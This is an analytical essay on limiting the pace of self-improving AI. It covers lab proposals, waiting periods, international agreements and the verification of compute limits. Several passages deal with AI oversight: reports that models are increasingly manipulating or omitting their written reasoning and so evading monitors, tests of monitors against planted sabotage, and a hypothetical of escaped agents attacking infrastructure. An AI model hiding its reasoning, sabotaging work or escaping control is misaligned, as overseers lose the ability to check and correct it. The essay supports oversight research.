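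Pachocki's September essay gave a technical reason to slow down. He reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and some of those messages have to be supervised in training. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress, and he wants the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace".

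Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested a more flexible rule. Each lab would work out how fast it could advance while remaining safe with its current procedures, and commit not to go faster. The commitment would lapse if keeping it made the lab fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. "Demonstrably" is essential, because most labs probably think their rivals are less careful. The exception would be narrow if an outside auditor had to confirm that the competitor was less cautious, but a lab that could decide this for itself would soon use the exception so often that the commitment no longer limited its pace.

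Congress could impose a limit instead, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, but that requires an agreed scale for measuring capability. Another problem is that the draft's limit would take effect only after 18 months. In the growth model with *r* at 1.5, capability would double six times in that period, so AI would be 64 times as capable when the limit began.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for limiting the pace of AI that improves itself. OpenAI's proposal, by Altman and Brockman, rests on two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

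The limits on capability would apply even to a well-aligned model. Altman and Brockman proposed them, in addition to safeguards, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as they wrote in a passage that Faisal quoted. Someone who cannot follow a system's reasons has to take its advice on trust, and after enough such decisions that person is no longer really in charge.

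For a scale, OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Take a passage the model has never seen, and note the probability *p* that it gave to each of the *N* words that actually came next. The perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Language models predict text in fragments of words. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score. Constantin reported that OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had published the company's scores a week earlier.

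Perplexity is a useful measure because it changes smoothly and an auditor can calculate it on text written after the model finished training. It also reflects the kind of ability that lets a model do more without written reasoning, which is one of Pachocki's worries. But it does not measure models "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time already predicted text better than people did. A lab could also stay within a limit on perplexity and keep improving its models by training them further in reasoning and tool use. That training can make them much better at research without improving their predictions of ordinary text.

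Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they gave no figure for it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes the current text, though a number would not be hard to add. A rule could, for example, bar a lab from training models with lower perplexity unless its monitors caught at least 95% of the sabotage attempts that outsiders had planted in test runs. If an auditor planted 59 such attempts and the monitors caught every one, the auditor could be 95% confident that the lab had met the standard, at least for sabotage of that kind. It would be harder to determine whether a model's own sabotage would look like the planted examples.

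### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. Parekh lists its five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Labs would assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers would be able to block both releases and internal training.
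3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have access like that of employees.
4. **A speed limit.** Labs would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** A lab could not train or deploy a model above set capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Testers' power over internal training goes beyond the bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, under which only a court could block a model.

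Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work immediately. Anthropic also postponed the first main stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei described these steps as experiments and said no incident had prompted the delay.

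The exemption for safety work is reasonable, but its limits will be hard to enforce. Pachocki pointed out that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general AI progress. His main example was training models on human feedback, which began as a way to make AI follow people's wishes and became essential to commercial chatbots. A researcher using a new model to study how models follow instructions could honestly call the project safety work and still improve the next product. Auditors would need to read a sample of the projects that used each new model during the wait.

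### What a 14-day wait achieves

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how long the lab takes to produce each new model. The table gives the total length of a cycle, including the wait, assuming the lab makes no progress on capabilities during the wait.

| Cycle without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 105 days (15% longer) | 151 days (66% longer) | 181 days (99% longer) |
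| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 90 days (3 times as long) | 120 days (4 times as long) |
| 7 days | 21 days (3 times as long) | 67 days (nearly 10 times as long) | 97 days (nearly 14 times as long) |

A fixed two-week wait makes little difference at the current pace of a new model every few months. If self-improvement ever reduced the cycle to a week, the same wait would take up most of the time from one model to the next. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when slowing it matters most, which is a good reason to adopt one early, while it causes little delay.

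The figures in the table are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the old model during the wait. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, they do in two weeks with the old model what they would have done in 11.7 days with the new one. The lab loses about 2.3 days of a 91-day cycle, or less than 3%. The loss grows as each model becomes a bigger improvement on the last.

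A wait also limits how often AI can improve its successor, but not how large each improvement is. A lab with a one-week cycle and a 14-day wait could still complete 17 cycles a year. If each cycle doubled capability, AI would become about 131,000 times as capable. With a 90-day wait, the lab would complete three or four cycles, and AI would become 8 to 16 times as capable. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. It would be better to commit in advance to a longer wait after a larger jump in capability, because the company will be under the most pressure not to extend the wait just after training a remarkable model. In the proposed law, the fifth principle would cover large jumps.

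### Objections to pacing

The most common objection is that rivals would not stop. According to Parekh, Amodei himself says that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs and that China is seldom more than a year behind them. Suppose a lab with a 91-day cycle is three months ahead and loses all the time it spends waiting. If it waited 14 days each cycle, it would lose about 49 days a year and keep its lead for almost two years, whereas a 90-day wait would take up half of every year and end its lead in six months. That probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and recommended 60 to 90 for everybody.

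So the objection is strong against a long delay by one lab but weak against a short one. It also supports a law, because a delay required of every American lab would not change their relative positions. The delay would still reduce their lead over China, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether countries can verify one another's slowdowns. An agreement among the labs alone would face the antitrust problem with joint delays.

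A second objection is that defenders need better models. Pachocki called this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because other people's AI will attack computer systems and perhaps help to design pathogens. Kahn called the reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular if the attackers' models come from other developers who will not slow down. It therefore weakens with each lab that joins a slowdown.

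The argument is also stronger for some uses of a new model than for others. Cybersecurity is already limited by how fast flaws are repaired, so a model that is even better at finding them would help little. Anthropic's exemption largely addresses this point by letting defenders use a new model on the first day while the company's capability researchers wait.

Some critics ask why the labs don't slow down now. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a pace he could do something about. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted in June that Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism was genuine, and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The labs have since shown that they can delay training for some weeks. This partly answers Giansiracusa, but it also makes it harder for the labs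 to argue that competition leaves them no choice.

However, a delay can achieve less than it appears to. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models after tests suggested they had advanced hacking skills. The computing power it allotted to them fell by about 59% the following week, but the allotment to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the reduction. Researchers who could not use Astra had apparently switched to other models. Anthropic's postponement could have a similar result if the idle chips went to experiments for the model after next. An auditor checking a slowdown should therefore measure the total computing power a lab devotes to improving capabilities, whichever models it uses.

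Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting Amodei set the pace while his company was winning the race. Whatever its motives, a leading company benefits if everyone slows by the same amount. The objection is a good reason to give someone else the final decision, as Amodei's proposed law would, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

### The case for a halt

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's September proposal was to slow to perhaps 50 km/h, when the only safe course was to stop the car. After the November essay, he revised the 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

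He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations after self-improvement took off to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra "year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and 84 days is less than a quarter of a year. The waits he recommends for a law would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the time he said was needed. By his own standard, the waits in Anthropic's experiment are far too short, and those in the law might be about right.

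People who want a full halt also think the law would be too weak. Nobody knows which generation of AI will be the first that people cannot control, and a lab that trains it may not get a second chance. OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement. They argue that when a failure could be permanent, a company should not proceed until it knows how to do so safely. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, applies this reasoning to the whole field. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it.

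The disagreement is partly about whether extra time makes each step safer. Suppose each of six generations carries a 5% chance of permanent loss of control. The total risk is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

If slowing down only postpones each step, the total risk stays at 26%, but it falls to about 11% if labs use the time to reduce the risk of each step to 2%. Supporters of pacing would call that a great improvement, while supporters of a halt would reply that no one should take an 11% risk with everybody's future.

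Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects it to bring great benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and believes it can be developed safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he also thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act on their own to any significant extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

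That last point supports a halt more than Amodei acknowledges. If current models offer almost endless material for safety research, researchers could work on them for years without anyone training a stronger one. His remaining objections are that a halt would delay valuable benefits and the fear that some developers would not comply. The second is more serious. If only careful labs paused, a less careful developer could catch up and pass them, and better software would keep lowering the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model in secret. Supporters of a halt need a way to detect such training, as do supporters of a 90-day wait, though a developer that cheats gains more from a long halt than from a short delay.

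## Extending the measures across borders

A developer can avoid one country's limits on training by training in another. The United States can set conditions for any company that sells AI to Americans, but this gives it little influence over a Chinese lab that trains a model at home and publishes the weights.

American labs could also leave the country, though not easily. To move, a frontier lab would need an enormous number of chips, the electricity to run them and staff willing to emigrate, and it would still have to obey American rules to keep its American customers. It could more easily stay in the United States and rent computers abroad for research it never sells. Renting already worries the Commerce Department, which moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should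 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Lehane did not want federal rules to drive innovation overseas, but he wrote that any industry standards would eventually have to extend beyond national borders. Stan reported that OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a push for global standards on self-improving AI.

### How long a national safeguard lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

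The gap was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It has grown daily since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The 64-day figure matters more to a regulator than the current gap, because it shows how long the safeguards on Fable 5.1 were in place before anyone could download a model of similar general ability and remove its safeguards. Other flagship open models were 71 to 175 days behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, and UK AISI estimated four to six. A safeguard that applies only to closed models therefore delays access to a similar model without safeguards by roughly two to six months.

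Defenders have more time to prepare if they can start before a model is released. If a lab tells the government when it finishes a model, 60 days before selling it, defenders have 124 days to prepare instead of 64.

The lag in a dangerous skill may also differ from the lag in general ability. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduced score was still far above the 33% that the model's predecessor had scored.

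National testing can use up some of the time it is meant to provide. If an American lab has to hold a model for 30 days and the open-weight developer works independently, the open model still arrives on the same date, so the gap between the two releases shrinks from 64 days to 34. If the open-weight developer needs the American model's answers to train its own, it has to wait too, and the gap stays at 64 days. Nobody has measured how much open-weight developers depend on the leading labs' models in this way.

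A government could forbid its own developers to publish weights. Mozilla reported that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, the best American open model, but it would not have applied to the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose model was about three months ahead of Ergo.

### Cooperation among technical institutes

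The easiest way to extend these measures across borders is for the government bodies that test models to work together. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

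The members have run several joint tests, including one in ten languages and one on AI agents. They learned more about their methods than about the models, because results depended on details such as how a question was translated and who judged the answer. These lessons are useful groundwork for trusting one another's results. If six labs release 36 major models a year, the labs would then face 36 tests instead of the 360 required when ten members each test every model.

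Technical staff can agree on how to measure a risk long before their governments agree on how much of it to accept. But the network cannot make a lab submit to a test, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a model. The network's members could invite Chinese researchers to compare methods on harmless tests, which would reveal little sensitive information and give both sides practice for harder joint work.

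### Agreements among like-minded states

In September 2026 a group of leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

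On 21 September, the signatories were 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, had not.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, includes companies as well as governments. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits frontier developers to building ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a reluctant lab argue that a test is inappropriate. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

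Published lists of the signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text includes verification among the areas that need immediate results.

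*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth. This criticism is fair, since the signatories set no common limit on risk and no deadlines for action.

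Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the ten principles include keeping humans in control and making models "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that it was unclear whether they bind anyone. It would be hard to audit a company against principles this general.

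The like-minded states have more power over AI labs than they have used. Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in these countries, and the tests they require cost $50 million. The lab would rather pay for the tests than lose $10 billion in sales. The European Union already has the legal powers to make such tests a condition of sale. But these countries can't use market access to control a model that an American lab keeps for its own research.

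On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum for governments, both created in 2025, but neither can inspect labs. The G20, which includes both the United States and China, may provide another opening. Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

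### Talks between the United States and China

A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, but it is also the hardest to reach. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American lab's escaped agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. They could also use it to send warnings, but neither government is known to be required to do so.

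The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them.

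The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major military actions", so it is unclear whether the agreement covers a drone that picks a single target. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war and would not limit what either country's labs develop.

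The same interview shows one obstacle to a broader deal. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the government protects that lead by restricting China's access to chips. China has little reason to open its data centres to a rival that would use what it learned to tighten the restrictions. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

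| Initiative | Duty | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | None | None | Joint tests of methods, not of compliance |
| Call for Control, September | None | None | Proposes exploring a body that could enable verification |
| Paris Call, November | Political promises, such as a means of shutdown | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Dumfries House Principles, December | Unclear | None reported | None reported |
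| Guterres's appeal, November | None | One year to develop a framework | Asks for independent oversight |
| US–China incident channel, September | No known duty to report | None reported | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November | Spoken only, by the American account | None | None |

Paris is the strongest of these on paper, but its promise to be able to shut a model down is much weaker than a promise to do so in defined circumstances.

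### How to verify a limit on development

Suppose a group of countries agrees that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until outsiders have approved the safeguards. Each government will want evidence that the others are complying.

| Method | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Count advanced chips | Smuggled chips, unregistered older ones, and those a country makes for itself | Makers keep sales records; there is no international register |
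| Inspect data centres | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are computing | Satellites can already find large sites; no treaty lets inspectors in |
| Report large training runs | Undeclared runs, and research made up of many small experiments | Some laws use compute thresholds; secure checks need development |
| Protect whistleblowers | Secrets known to a few loyal people; states that punish informants | Channels exist in some countries but not across borders |

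Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a register could record each chip as it leaves the factory and who then owns it. In late 2025 Nvidia developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with a distant server, but customers don't have to install it.

A simple calculation shows how many chips a cheat would need. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. With 10,000 of them, the forbidden run would take

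10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If one developer had 140,000 H100s in a single place, it could finish in three weeks. Monthly inspections would probably catch the first cheat in time, but could easily miss the second until the model was complete. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it builds its own, and a register of American designs would not include those.

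**Data centres.** With cooling and other equipment, 140,000 H100s would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Epoch AI has used satellite images and public permits since 2025 to track the largest sites. But 10,000 chips need only about 14 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres use, so supporters of a strict ban would inspect much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

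Inspectors who get inside a data center can count the chips, but they cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

**Training runs.** Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. An inspector would pick some of those moments at random, and the lab would have to produce the matching copies of the model and the training data. The inspector would then rerun that part of the training and check whether the result matched. If 300 segments of a long run were false and the inspector reran a random 1% of all segments, the chance of catching at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The rerun would have to take place on a computer that both countries trusted, since the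 lab would otherwise be handing over its most valuable secrets.

A limit on single training runs would do little to restrain self-improving AI, because automated research consists largely of agents writing code and running thousands of small experiments. Inspectors would need a record of everything the chips did. Even that might not show whether a lab had kept to a waiting period like Amodei's, because compliance depends on which model the researchers were using.

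A lab's staff would know if it broke the rules. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, and the Paris Call's signatories promised similar channels. An engineer who exposed a secret state project would need asylum as well as a confidential way to report it. A treaty could also let inspectors interview staff in private.

None of these methods is good enough alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described six largely independent layers, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. It concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested.

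### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

OpenAI's 2023 plan took the IAEA as its model, and Amodei thinks the most powerful AI may come to resemble nuclear material. The IAEA's work is largely accounting. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors take measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They plan around a fixed amount, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. They aim to notice within about a month if that much of the most readily usable material has gone missing.

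Physics keeps that amount from changing much, but a limit on computing power weakens as training becomes more efficient. If training became ten times more efficient, the cheat with 10,000 chips would need 29 days instead of 290 to build an equally capable model, and the run would fall within the treaty's limit. The signatories would have to keep agreeing on lower limits.

Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so inspectors could find every chip in place even after a copy had gone abroad. Missing plutonium, by contrast, leaves a shortfall in the stock.

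Inspectors can be misled even about physical things. Before 1991 Iraq ran part of its secret weapons programme at a site the IAEA regularly visited. The inspectors missed it because they looked mainly at the material Iraq had declared. They would face the same problem with a data centre that serves customers during the day and trains a forbidden model at night.

An AI limit would also differ politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and did not require them to accept inspections. An AI limit would have to bind the leaders in AI first. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Anthropic Institute used as a loose model for a pause, is closer because it bound the two leading nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile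 factories for 13 years. Inspectors at a factory gate could check for missiles leaving, but they would not see an AI model being sent out over a network.

Nuclear inspection also took years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Guterres has asked for an AI framework within a year, and open-weight models can catch up with the leading models in a few months.

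The nuclear comparison works best for chips, which, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and easy to count. A register could start with new chips before any treaty exists. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, seven-eighths of it will be in registered chips after three years. The older, unregistered chips would matter less each year, although this would be partly offset as training becomes cheaper.
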